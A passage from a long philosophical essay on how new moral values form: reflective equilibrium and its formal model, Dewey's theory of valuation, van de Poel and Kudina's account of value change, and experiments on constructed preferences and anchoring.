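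Joseph Raz objected in 1982 that the filter defeats its own purpose, because a description of a person's moral capacity shouldn't begin by leaving out some of her moral judgments. She will probably abandon the weak ones as she reflects, but that is no reason to exclude them beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone on the far right who feels a faint attraction to equality and liberty. If he discards every judgment he is unsure of, he loses the ones that might have led him to better principles.

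Knight argues against the filter using an example in which two principles, P and Q, give different verdicts on the same ten cases. A person leans slightly towards P's verdict in every case, but in one of them he is also completely confident of Q's. If he counts only confident judgments, Q fits one and P fits none, so he must favour Q. Knight accepts that one strong conviction may outweigh nine weak ones, but finds it bizarre to give the nine no weight. Ines is worse off, because the filter leaves her with nothing that favours either principle.

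Defenders of the filter can answer that people often hesitate because they have misunderstood a case or can't imagine it properly. Scanlon thinks it would be good to account for all our judgments, but he treats the confident ones as a practical place to start. Knight concedes that people who are short of time may have to use the filter. According to Brun, Betz and Beisbart's survey *Reflective equilibrium* (2025), Michael Schmidt leaves the filter out of his minimal definition of the method but allows that particular inquiries may justify it.

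Brun and colleagues also describe a proposal by Folke Tersman that would exclude more judgments. He thinks that when people disagree with someone as well placed to judge as they are, they should not use the disputed judgment as a starting point. This makes them less likely to reach radically different conclusions, but Tersman admits that starting from fewer judgments also makes each of them less likely to find a unique answer. New cases tend to divide people as well as make them hesitate, so his rule would often remove the few judgments that the confidence filter left.

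It seems better to keep hesitant judgments but give them little weight. They will rarely matter in familiar cases, where people have many firmer ones. In a new case, a slight inclination may decide the matter because there is nothing to weigh against it. A slight inclination is a weak basis for a policy on punishing prisoners. If Ines chose a principle because of a hunch, she should be no more confident in the principle than she was in the hunch.

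### Judgments about imaginary cases

Ines could have thought about the drug before anyone invented it. Philosophers often test principles on imaginary cases, and the patient on the ventilator would have been an imaginary case for a doctor in 1920. If people can trust their judgments about such cases, they can collect some of the missing evidence in advance.

Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, argue that a case can be as strange as you like, provided most people in the audience can form a definite belief about it and still hold that belief after some reflection. In one of their examples, a seven-footed creature with a snout steps out of a spaceship and asks the way to the library. They expect everyone to agree that it would be wrong to kill it to find out how it tastes.

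Readers are sure of their judgment about this creature, even though none of them had a stance on it before. Their confidence probably comes from values they already hold, as with the deep-sea animal that feels pain. If that is usually where confidence comes from, the filter will mainly keep judgments about new cases that people could have worked out from those values anyway.

Other imaginary cases don't produce a clear judgment. Derek Parfit imagined a parent and child trapped in collapsing wreckage with a stranger called Black. The parent could save the child by using Black's body as a shield, but she would lose a leg. He could also save himself, but she would lose the other leg. He saves only the child. Stoner and Swartwood can't tell whether he acts wrongly, because the case is very intricate and leaves out details they would want to know, such as why Black refuses to help. Real cases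 can be just as complicated. The first doctors to use ventilators had to think about the law, the family and the patients waiting for beds all at once. Imagining a simpler case might have helped them think more clearly about at least one of these questions.

People can also be confident about a case they have not really imagined. Parfit described a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, which at first seems plainly irrational. But when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone, and Sharon Street argues that it is very hard to imagine being such a man. Stoner and Swartwood conclude that readers should put little trust in their first reaction, because it is hard to take up his point of view. They say most Americans today would have the same difficulty with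 the point of view of someone born into slavery. Ines may find it just as hard to imagine a night of agony that she knows she will forget.

Peter Singer has a more general reason for distrust. Most people think it is worse to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills him. Singer suggests that our ancestors evolved a strong reaction to killing by hand but that there has been no time to evolve one to killing with a switch, and he thinks this difference has no moral importance. If he is right, people may judge a new technology mildly just because it doesn't trigger one of these evolved reactions. Ines might be horrified by a whip but calm about an injection for this reason alone. Defenders of the wide method reply that she can treat Singer's theory as a background theory and correct for the bias it describes.

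### When a new judgment conflicts with an old one

Suppose Ines has firmly concluded that using the drug is not cruel, and then remembers the guard and the forgetful prisoner. She has always thought the guard cruel, but her reason for excusing the drug's use would excuse him too. She has to give up one of the two judgments or find a relevant difference between the cases.

Catherine Elgin would presume in favour of the older judgment. People can always make their beliefs agree by ignoring whatever doesn't fit, she argues, so something outside the process has to constrain it. DePaul gives older judgments no such priority, since Ines may have learned more about cruelty from the drug than she knew when she condemned the guard. Elgin accepts that good reasons can overturn an initial judgment, so the two disagree less than it appears. Their dispute also doesn't affect Ines's first judgment about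 the drug, because she had no earlier view of it.

### A formal model

Critics often complain that instructions such as "adjust each to the other" are too vague to follow. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, therefore turned the narrow version into a procedure that a computer can carry out. An agent in their model has a set of *commitments*, the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, a set of principles. Each pair of commitments and theory receives a score:

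score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

*Account* measures how well the theory's implications match the agent's commitments. *Systematicity* is high if a few principles have many implications. *Faithfulness* measures how many of her initial commitments she has kept, and new commitments don't lower it. The three weights come from Beisbart and colleagues' main examples. A larger weight on faithfulness makes the method more conservative, so someone who agrees with Elgin would want to give it some weight, while DePaul could set its weight to zero.

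The program holds the commitments fixed and finds the theory with the best score, then holds the theory fixed and finds the best commitments. It repeats these steps until nothing changes. It always stops, because the number of possible states is finite and the score never falls.

In one example, the agent accepts three sentences that follow from one principle, and one of them contradicts the only rival principle. She adopts the first principle and everything else it implies, including a verdict on a question she had not answered before. In another example, her initial commitments support two incompatible principles equally. Two end points then tie for best, and the program chooses between them at random.

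We can also model Ines's case with eight questions: whether each of the five old punishments is cruel, whether the drug is, and whether each of the two principles is true. The suffering principle implies an answer to all eight, including that the recovery principle is false. Ines has answered only five. The model deducts 0.3 for each implication of her theory that she has not yet accepted, so the penalties come to 0.9 and her account score is 1 − (0.9/8)² ≈ 0.987. It rises to 1 when she accepts the rest, including that the drug is cruel. Systematicity is also 1 because she has only one principle, and faithfulness is 1 because she has given nothing up, so her total is 1, the highest possible score. But if she starts with the recovery principle, the same calculation gives her a total of 1 for accepting that the drug is *not* cruel, so the program would in effect choose between the two answers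 at random.

If Ines had also begun with the commitment that the drug is cruel, only the suffering principle could have given her a score of 1. The model does not distinguish firm commitments from hesitant ones, so a hunch would have had the same effect. Beisbart and colleagues mention this limitation and say that weights would be easy to add.

They also ran the procedure from 500 random starting points. 95% of the runs ended in a state with the best available score, and 75% of those states were full equilibria, in which the theory implied all the agent's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88% of the runs ended in a state with the best available score, and 65% of those states were full equilibria.

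Later simulations tested whether agents reach the same end point. Brun and colleagues report that Andreas Freivogel, using the same model, found that a single agent fairly often has only one possible end point. Agents with different initial views reached the same one much more rarely, though their views became more similar. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), Baumgaertner and Lassiter used a different model and found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though every member reached one. In their later work, agents treated one another's verdicts as precedents and were more likely to agree the more they communicated. The exact rates probably mean little. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), Freivogel and Cacean tested the 2021 model and three variants, and the results depended so heavily on the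 weights and the number of sentences that they could draw no general conclusion about performance.

Beisbart and colleagues also assume that the list of relevant sentences is complete from the start, so their agent can lack an answer to a question but can't meet a question she has never thought of. This matters for Ines because, before anyone had thought of the drug, her two principles might have agreed about every punishment she could imagine, and she would have had no reason to prefer either. If she had happened to write down the shorter one, the drug would later have seemed like a case she had already decided. Rawls allowed that the course of a person's reflection may affect where it ends.

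Some critics think a method with several possible results is arbitrary. D. W. Haslett complains that coherence may require us to choose one of two incompatible principles without determining which. Knight replies that no method can settle such questions without relying on someone's judgment. Scanlon adds that if two people both reflect well and still disagree, we can accept that their conclusions are equally justified. These replies may be enough to defend the method as a way of justifying beliefs, but they still allow Ines to follow it faultlessly and reach either verdict on the drug. By Ammann's test, her values would then have changed.

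### A method for a changing morality

Wibren van der Burg sees the possibility of reaching an unexpected conclusion as a reason to use reflective equilibrium. In *Dynamic Ethics*, van der Burg (2003) argues that philosophers who look for timeless principles can give little help with new problems, because both sides can usually appeal to the same principle. For example, people have used Kant's principle of respect for persons to argue both for and against euthanasia. In reflective equilibrium, people can also revise a principle in light of their judgment about a particular case.

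He traces moral change mainly to people's reactions to new cases together with their *ideals*, such as privacy or democracy, which always mean more than any rule can capture. A rule against opening other people's letters doesn't apply directly to a new kind of camera, but someone who cares about privacy can ask what privacy would mean there. Small adjustments may then lead much further than anyone intended. In the 1960s, for example, a few people in the Dutch churches cautiously asked for more sympathy towards homosexuals, but they did not have same-sex marriage in mind.

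Van der Burg warns against insisting too strictly on coherence, since almost any change in moral views will cause some conflict at first. He says that people who feel that animals have a value of their own, for example, should not dismiss the feeling just because they can't yet explain it in terms of existing theories. In a later paper, according to Brun and colleagues, he also rejects the restriction to confident judgments.

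Van der Burg acknowledges that this openness has a drawback. While people's views are changing, they can't tell whether the change is progress, decline or just an adaptation to new circumstances. Ines's faint unease about the drug may mean that she is among the first to notice a new kind of cruelty, or only that she is squeamish. She also can't wait for the process to finish if the prison wants to use the drug next week. Van der Burg says that people in her position need provisional conclusions that are good enough to act on, and should keep looking for experiences that might overturn them. Van der Burg especially recommends talking to people whose lives are very different from one's own, so Ines could begin with the prisoners.

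## How practical inquiry forms new values

In Van der Burg's account, people can act before they have finished working out what to value. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought they must, because they learn part of what to value from the results of acting. In *The Construction Of Good*, a chapter of his 1929 book *The Quest for Certainty*, Dewey complained that people either appealed to eternal values or treated whatever they happened to enjoy as good. He wanted people to treat their standards as hypotheses and test them by acting on them.

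### From unease to a new standard

Dewey thought that people mostly act from habit and start to reflect on what they value when a habit stops working. Suppose Ines, a prison inspector, has always looked for mistreatment by asking the prisoners. She asks the man who received the drug last night, and he cheerfully says he has no complaints. She feels that something is wrong but can't say what. Dewey called this an *indeterminate situation*. It becomes a problem only once she knows what the trouble is. According to University of Houston course notes on his *Logic*, Dewey held that the doubt belongs to the situation as well as to the person in it.

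Ines also recoils from the man's cheerfulness before she has thought about it. Dewey called an immediate liking or aversion like this a *valuing* or *prizing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a baby that spits out bitter food with no idea what it is rejecting.

Next, Ines tries to say what is wrong. At first she thinks it is the pain, but she has seen prisoners in pain before and never felt like this. Then she realises that the guards could do anything to this man at night and he could never report it, which gives her a problem she can work on.

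She tries the standards she already has. Honesty doesn't help much, because the guards have told no lies. The rule that every prisoner may complain doesn't help either, because this man can't remember anything to complain about. So she tries something new, persuading the prison to film each night and show prisoners the film the next day. Some prisoners make complaints that she can investigate, but others are so distressed that they beg her to stop. She then lets each prisoner decide whether to watch. If that had failed too, she might have had to reconsider what the problem was, as a doctor may reconsider a diagnosis when the treatment doesn't work.

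By now Ines believes that people should be able to find out what others did to them without their knowledge. A year later she hears of a hospital where students practise examinations on unconscious patients without telling them, and she objects at once. She has applied her conclusion about the prison to the hospital, so it has become one of her values.

### Three things that Dewey called a value

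Dewey used the word "value" for three things that arise at different points in this story. Ines's aversion is an *immediate value*, which she simply has and can't argue about. The arrangement with the films is a value as the *result of judgment*. Dewey thought that a practical judgment includes doing what it recommends, so he could say that judgments create new values. The standard she applies to the hospital is a *generalised value*, the only one of the three that a person carries from case to case as a standard.

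An immediate value is a poor guide on its own. Dewey wrote that the fact that someone desires a thing "only raises the question of its desirability". He compared "that thing has been eaten" with "that thing is edible". Someone who has just eaten a strange mushroom knows that it has been eaten, but has to know what it does to people before calling it edible. Similarly, someone who calls an arrangement satisfactory is predicting that it will keep working, and being pleased with it today is not enough to support that prediction.

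Dewey also held the unusual view that people decide how much each of their values should count while making a choice, rather than just looking up how much they already care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who usually buys cheap, durable suits and now needs one for interviews for a much better-paid job. He has to decide how much price, durability and style should each count this time, because the old weights may not suit the new purpose. If this is right, Ruth would have decided how much privacy mattered while comparing the keys and the cameras, rather than applying a weight she already had. She could have reconsidered even the choice between the basic versions, which her old preference seemed to settle.

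But the man wants a better job throughout, so perhaps he only gives style more weight as a means to getting it. Dewey would reply that people revise their ends as well as their means. For example, a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only way across is a narrow log, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side, so she decides she doesn't want to go to the lake after all. But she changes her mind only because she already wants to avoid injury. Dewey accepted that every inquiry relies on something the person holds dear and does not question at the time, but he added that she can question it later. This is plausible, but it means no single inquiry creates a value out of nothing.

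### Three patterns of change

In 2022 van de Poel and Olya Kudina, another philosopher of technology, built a theory of value change on Dewey's work. They keep only Dewey's generalised values, which they define as evaluative devices that people carry over from earlier experiences and share to some extent with the rest of society.

In van de Poel and Kudina's main example, Jane is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She would like to eat all of them, but she also values justice. She finds out that Bob is less hungry and concludes that she may take three. Van de Poel and Kudina call this *value dynamism*, in which someone reinterprets a value for the case at hand without changing the general standard.

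If Jane goes on to divide other things by need, and many other people independently do the same, their society may come to understand justice as shares according to need instead of equal shares. This is *value adaptation*. It requires the new interpretation to carry over to other situations, though the old one may survive beside it. People may also change the relative importance of their values without reinterpreting them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, health gained importance relative to privacy, and later lost some of it.

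*Value emergence* is rarer. People try their existing values on an indeterminate situation, find that none of them resolves it, and arrive at a solution that is not a new version of any old value. Van de Poel and Kudina call this solution a *proto-value*. It becomes a value only if people keep running into similar situations and others reach a similar solution, so that they can detach it from the original case.

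Jane may not be reinterpreting anything. If she has always thought that justice means dividing things by need, she only had to learn how hungry Bob was. She has to reinterpret justice only if she used to think it meant equal shares, or had never decided what it meant. Value dynamism therefore includes cases that a person's values and the facts already settle, as well as cases they leave open.

### The camera at the next table

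In 2013, Google introduced Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and an Internet connection. Google promised that wearers would keep control over their data, which is one common understanding of privacy. But the people around them couldn't tell whether a wearer was filming, and felt uncomfortable on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms. Some called the device "the end of privacy as we know it".

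According to van de Poel and Kudina, people responded by developing new understandings of privacy. Some concerned how people build an identity, and others concerned *civil inattention*, the courtesy of not paying strangers too much attention in public. Van de Poel and Kudina classify the case as value dynamism to the extent that these ideas applied only to Glass, and as adaptation to the extent that people later used them in wider debates about digital technology.

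Some of the discomfort can be explained without a new understanding of privacy. A diner who minds that a stranger may be recording her wants control over information about herself, just as the wearer does. Google had considered the wearer's privacy but not the diner's, and anyone could point this out using Google's own definition. But if the diner could see that the camera was off and still disliked having it pointed at her, control over information would not explain her reaction. She would need something like civil inattention to explain it. The case supports van de Poel and Kudina only if enough people reacted in this way.

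### A right to be forgotten

Before the Internet, people forgot most of what they learned about strangers, but a search engine can bring up a conviction or an embarrassing photograph decades later. One person lost a teaching job over an old Facebook picture showing bottles of alcohol. Others found it hard to get work because the first search result for their name mentioned a crime they had already served their sentence for. People began to ask companies to remove such material, and in 2014 Europe recognised a "right to be forgotten" after Mario Costeja González brought a case against Google.

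Van de Poel and Kudina classify this as value adaptation because many separate disputes had led to a lasting change, and a value that people had rarely emphasised had acquired a new meaning. They admit that it could also count as emergence, if the value was new, or dynamism, if people only had to rebalance values they already held. Since 1974, for instance, Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act had allowed people to ignore some convictions after a certain time, and courts had already weighed celebrities' privacy against the public's right to know.

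How we classify the right to be forgotten depends on which earlier value we compare it with. Van de Poel and Kudina say that the Internet rested on the value of remembering everything forever. The right to be forgotten is nearly the opposite, so it is hard to see it as an adaptation of that value. Compared with the British law, it looks like an old standard that people applied to search results. Many people may have had no earlier standard, because they had no reason to ask whether they valued being forgotten while it happened without anyone's help.

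### Whether sustainability was new

Van de Poel and Kudina's main real-world example of value emergence is sustainability. They say it became a shared concern only in the twentieth century, after pesticides had destroyed wildlife and people had begun to doubt that economic growth would always make life better. In 1987 a United Nations commission published the Brundtland report on sustainable development, which made the idea prominent in public debate. None of the older values was enough to address the problem alone, because people wanted development but also had to accept limits to growth.

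The idea of sustainability has a long history. Plato worried about damage to the land, and the term dates from 1713, when it referred to replenishing forests in Germany. A forester who cuts no more trees than will grow back, and who cares about his grandchildren, has much of what he needs to care about sustainability. Once he learns that factories can damage the whole planet, he may be able to work out the rest by combining values he already holds and applying them to the new facts.

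He would need a new value if he also came to think that people should live in harmony with nature even when no human would lose by doing otherwise. Some people who value sustainability do think this, while others only want to leave enough for their descendants. "Sustainability" is therefore probably an extension of old values for some people and a new value for others. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives a clearer contrast. Van de Poel and his colleagues count sustainability as a new value, but not health, because people already valued health and only had to learn, through long use of wind turbines, that the turbines affected the health of people nearby.

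Van de Poel and Kudina also describe an imaginary society that does not yet value justice or sharing. People who have food keep it, and the others get angry. But everyone sometimes goes hungry, so they gradually discover that sharing works better. Sharing spreads until people judge one another by whether they share.

At first, sharing is only a strategy for getting enough to eat. It becomes a value when someone who is well fed disapproves of a man for keeping everything, even though nobody went hungry as a result. This standard is not a version of the wish to eat, which could instead have led each family to guard its own store. So if such a society is possible, a value can emerge without being adapted from an old one. A sceptic will doubt that it is possible, because people who get angry at a man for keeping all the food may already think he is treating them unfairly.

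### Whether unease is already a value

The sceptic's doubt applies to every case of value emergence. If the drug conflicted with none of Ines's values, why was she uneasy about it? Van de Poel and Kudina reply, following Dewey, that an indeterminate situation can feel unpleasant even to people who have no value by which to judge it. Once they start to think, they will try out the values they already have, but these may prove useless.

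The reply is right if "values" means standards. A baby that spits out bitter food has no standard for food. Similarly, Ines's unease may be an evaluative stance, or the beginning of one, towards a single man at breakfast, but she doesn't have a value in this sense until she has something she can apply to the next case.

It doesn't explain why Ines felt uneasy about this and not about something else. Luntley, in *What's the Problem with Dewey?*, compares the start of an inquiry to an itch, and its end to a feeling that things fit again. He argues that such an itch must disturb some pattern in a person's experience, and that Dewey needs to explain what the disturbance is and what would settle it. Eames, in *Value Theory*, also finds Dewey vague about how valuing turns into evaluation. If the pattern is a standard that Ines could not yet put into words, she already had a latent value.

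Some unease plainly comes from values that people already hold but cannot yet put into words. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens a discussion of Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation*, which is about how people find words for moral experiences such as sexual harassment. One contributor, Kristina Gehrman, recalls struggling to say what her first child meant to her. She loved him before she found the words. Similarly, a woman whose employer kept touching her before anyone spoke of "sexual harassment" could have known that he was wronging her. In that case, the term would have helped her explain a value she already held.

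To tell whether Ines was in the same position, we could ask what would have removed her unease. If nothing but letting the prisoners see the films would have removed it, she probably cared from the start about people knowing what others had done to them. But she might have been equally relieved if the prison had stopped using the drug, or if a judge had sat in the cell every night. Each of these would have suggested a different standard to apply at the hospital. In that case, her unease would have started the inquiry but not determined which standard she reached.

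### What counts as a solution

Dewey judged a value by whether it solves the problem that prompted the inquiry. But Ines described the problem herself, and her description may change during the inquiry. The prison's governor might say the problem was an inspector who kept asking questions, and solve it by keeping her out. Even Ines's unease could disappear for a bad reason, such as her getting used to what troubled her.

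*Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2024) describes a dispute about privacy. Some think it is nearly obsolete because most people will trade it for convenience, while others think this pressure makes it more precious than ever. If diners stop minding the cameras around them, the tension that started the inquiry is gone. They may have solved a problem, or they may have lost something they should have kept. Which one is true depends on how much privacy matters, and the inquiry was supposed to find that out.

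Dewey had several answers. He asked about the wider consequences for everyone, which would count against the governor, and he thought the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies would desire. But someone who judges a solution by these standards already relies on a fairly rich morality, and it is hard to see how Dewey's method could test that morality without assuming it. Van de Poel and Kudina add that whether a value solves a problem depends largely on the external world. This is true of a society that tries to fish sustainably, since its fish may die out whatever anyone believes. It is less helpful for the diners, because nothing outside them will collapse if they stop caring about privacy.

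Scientists face a similar difficulty when they revise a theory to fit disappointing results, and they can reduce it by stating their predictions in advance. Ines could also write down, before the filming starts, that she will have been wrong if, after three months, prisoners still can't report mistreatment. She may later decide that this was the wrong test, but she will need a reason besides the fact that her plan failed it. Setting the test in advance prevents her from counting every result as a success, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. Another inspector could describe the problem as pain, get the drug banned, and pass her own test just as well.

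Some experiments are also hard to undo. Gehrman discusses critics of same-sex marriage who regard marriage itself as a patriarchal institution. Supporters hoped same-sex marriages would help change that, but nobody could find out whether they would until many couples had married, and by then it was too late to go back. Dewey's method works best for solutions that people can try on a small scale and abandon if they fail.

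### How a community settles a new norm

Ines may now object to what the hospital does, but it is unclear why a standard she worked out in a prison should apply to the hospital. Henry Richardson's *Articulating the moral community* (2018) offers an account of how new norms become binding on everyone. He argues that morality leaves some questions objectively open, and that the community of all persons has the authority to settle them.

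Cruft (2023), in *Moral powers and the moral community*, explains how this is supposed to work. One person has a right that another must respect, but morality doesn't settle exactly what that requires. The two work out a solution between them, and others copy it until it becomes common practice. Finally the community ratifies the norm, which doesn't take a parliament or a vote, only broad recognition that it is a "reasonable response to a moral problem".

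Richardson gives an example from medical research in which researchers test a drug in a poor region where patients normally get no treatment. The researchers owe the volunteers some care, but it may be unclear whether they may give some volunteers a placebo. The norm that emerged forbids placebos unless the researchers want to know whether a relatively cheap treatment would be better for the local people than none.

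Richardson does not think that agreement alone can create a norm. At a seminar that Pinkard (2015) describes in *Henry Richardson's Presentation to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, he argued that everyone might agree and still be wrong, and that morality binds future generations, who can't agree to anything yet. One participant objected that if morality has run out, people must decide for some other reason, so it is mysterious how they end up with a moral reason. Richardson answered that higher-order moral norms give the community the power to settle such questions. Similarly, a woman who promises to help her neighbour move house has a duty to turn up, even if she did not offer for a moral reason.

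On this account, people can fill gaps in morality but mostly cannot overturn what it already settles. Cruft notes, however, that Richardson at one point allows future generations to undo norms that earlier ones added. Filling a gap with a new norm is a genuine change by Ammann's test, because the community could have filled it differently.

Richardson adds that the two people who begin the process must not believe that the question is open, because he thinks they would stop taking it seriously if they did. They will therefore tend to feel that they are finding out what the duty already required, even though they are helping to create it. If he is right, feeling that you have discovered a value is weak evidence that it was there before. Cruft thinks people would do better to know that they may be creating a duty, since they would then proceed more carefully. Cruft seems right, because a researcher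 can admit that morality doesn't settle how to treat her volunteers and still think hard about what they need.

The history of brain death only partly fits this account. The new criterion spread from individual doctors to much of the world, but the patients were in a coma and could not help work out what doctors owed them. Countries also settled on different tests, so it is doubtful on Richardson's account that the community of all persons has ratified any of them.

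Sometimes a law comes before wide agreement. Nickel recounts the philosopher Robert Baker's study of dissection in nineteenth-century England, where doctors needed corpses for research and teaching but most people thought it wrong to desecrate the dead. The conflict produced a profitable illegal trade in bodies. Parliament responded with the Anatomy Acts, which Baker argues then changed how people saw a corpse. Van de Poel and Kudina would explain the crisis as a lasting tension between people's immediate reactions and their general values, which no local inquiry had been able to resolve. Baker thinks a moral revolution changes most people's values. Nigel Pleasants disputes that it has to change individual minds at all, and people can follow a new rule about the dead for years while their feelings stay the same.

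## What experiments show about values stated on the spot

Psychologists can ask living people for the same opinion in several ways to see whether it changes. Nobody can now do this for how people in nineteenth-century England felt about dissection before and after the Anatomy Acts. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have found that people's opinions often change depending on how they are asked, especially when the subject is new to them.

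In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter first published in 1980, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein wrote that researchers usually assume people have fairly definite opinions about how desirable things are, and that careful questions reveal these opinions without changing them. But someone who doesn't know what she wants will look for hints in the question. The interviewer may then confuse her, suggest a correct answer, or make her sound surer than she is. The psychologists called values like hers *labile*, meaning that they shift easily.

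In 1991 Fischhoff contrasted two views of the values people bring to an interview. On one view, people have an *articulated* value for every question anyone might ask and only have to report it. On the other, they have a few *basic* values and must infer the rest. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) favours the second view, because people can't know what they want in every possible situation. This is close to Ammann's premise that people are bounded agents. But a person's basic values may allow several answers to a new question, or only one, as when the man who is against pain learns of a new animal that feels it.

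A *constructed preference* is one that a person puts together when asked for it, instead of retrieving it from memory. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to describe where stated preferences might come from. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The first is more like someone who has a latent value and reports it with some error. Slovic thinks the evidence mostly supports the third, whose calls correspond to constructed preferences.

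### Two bets in Las Vegas

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of the early experiments on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Gamblers chose between pairs of bets such as these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- a safer bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24;
- a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. Later they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about 88% of the time they asked more for the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

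People with such preferences can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a woman prefers the safer bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 15. Someone can sell her the long shot for 15 chips, trade her the safer bet for it, and then buy the safer bet back for 8. She has lost 7 chips and has no bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott responded in 1979 with experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They tested thirteen possible flaws, including the possibility that people behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment. They offered special incentives and had economists run the sessions, but the preference reversals remained.

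People seem to attend more to the chance of winning when they choose between bets, but to start from the prize and adjust too little for the odds when they price one. This can lead them to choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Slovic and two colleagues found that these reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, which people can't compare with a price as directly as money.

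This explanation is compatible with people having stable values. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues studied people who both rated apartments and chose between them. They argue that what each feature is worth to a person can stay constant while she weighs the features differently in the two tasks. A reversal shows that her answers can't both reflect a single underlying ranking, but she may still have one.

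### The price of an unpleasant noise

In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tried to observe people making up a value from scratch. They needed an experience with no market price that people could sample first, so nobody would have to guess what it was like. They chose a high-pitched scream, similar to a broadcast warning signal, played through headphones.

In their main experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nearly all of them students, listened to the noise for 30 seconds. The researchers had randomly assigned them to groups, and asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. Psychologists call a number like the 10 or 50 cents in these questions an *anchor*. The remaining third of the participants did not get this question.

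In each of the nine real trials that followed, the participant stated the smallest payment she would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. A computer drew a random price between 5 cents and a dollar. If that price was higher than hers, she heard the noise and received the computer's price. If it was lower, she got neither. This gave her a reason to state her true minimum, because if she asked for more, she might miss a payment she would have accepted, and if she asked for less, she might have to hear the noise for a payment she considered too small.

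Participants who had first considered 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for 39.8 cents, and those with no anchor asked for 43.9 cents. The 20-cent difference between the two anchored groups is about 0.9 standard deviations if the groups were of equal size. The 10-cent group did not differ significantly from the group with no anchor. The amounts the groups asked for moved no closer together over the nine trials, although participants knew the noise very well by the end.

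Yet their prices rose sensibly with the length of the noise. Across all groups, people asked for about 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. Anyone who saw only one participant's prices would have thought that participant knew how much she disliked the noise. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*, meaning that people respond sensibly to differences between options but start from a level that could easily have been different.

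They found the same pattern in other experiments:

| What people valued | Participants | Anchor | After a low anchor | After a high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cordless keyboard | 55 | Last two digits of their social security number, in dollars | $16 (lowest fifth) | $56 (highest fifth) |
| The noise, for 100 to 600 seconds | 90 | First three digits of the same number, as dollars and cents | $3.55 | $5.76 |
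| The noise, sold at auction | 53 | 10 cents or $1 | About 43 cents | About $1.30 |
| The noise, to avoid a drink containing vinegar | 59 | 1 or 3 minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

The social security numbers matter because participants might have taken the experimenter's 50 cents as a hint about a fair price, but they could not have taken their own numbers that way. The result with the drink shows that people can be arbitrary about things other than money.

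### How a first answer limits the next

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people come to a question with a range of acceptable prices. In their example, a shopper would pay between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for the average wine, she must from then on value the rare one at more than $25, though a minute earlier she might have refused to pay that much for it. Ruth, who had to weigh privacy against safety, was in the same position after she chose the face-recognising cameras.

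The order of the questions can therefore matter as much as the anchor. In the experiment with longer noises, some participants began with 100 seconds and asked for $3.78, then asked for $5.56 for 300 seconds and $7.15 for 600. Others began with 600 seconds and asked for $5.16, then $3.65 for 300 seconds and $2.01 for 100. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, but the first group asked for $1.91 more than the second for the same 300 seconds. Edwin's use of "ave" similarly depended on where he first saw the aeroplane.

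People's first answers also continue to affect their later ones after they see new anchors. Ariely and colleagues gave 44 students three different noises, each with its own anchor. Half saw the anchors in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents, and half in the reverse order. For the last noise, students who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. The first anchor therefore had more effect than the latest one.

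Schwab and the French doctors may have disagreed about the ventilator case because they had different hidden stances from the start. In these experiments, researchers assigned people to groups at random, so any hidden stances should be about the same in each group on average, and the difference in prices must come from the anchor. The anchor could still have distorted people's reports of a price they already had. But if people started with a range of prices rather than a single price, that better explains why experience with the noise didn't remove the anchor's effect, and why the first anchor mattered more than the last.

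*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even when they have sampled it. This is more serious than being unsure of a price, because a person who can't tell whether she would pay for something or want to be paid for it has no evaluative stance towards it in the ordinary sense.

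### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing anchoring effects. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated part of the 2003 work in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and urged caution about surprising first results in general. They found some anchoring, but a blog summary, *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015), puts the smallest effects at about half the original size. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones and that Maniadis and colleagues had misread them as a failure to replicate. Such disputes are common because a small study can miss statistical significance and still be compatible with a large effect.

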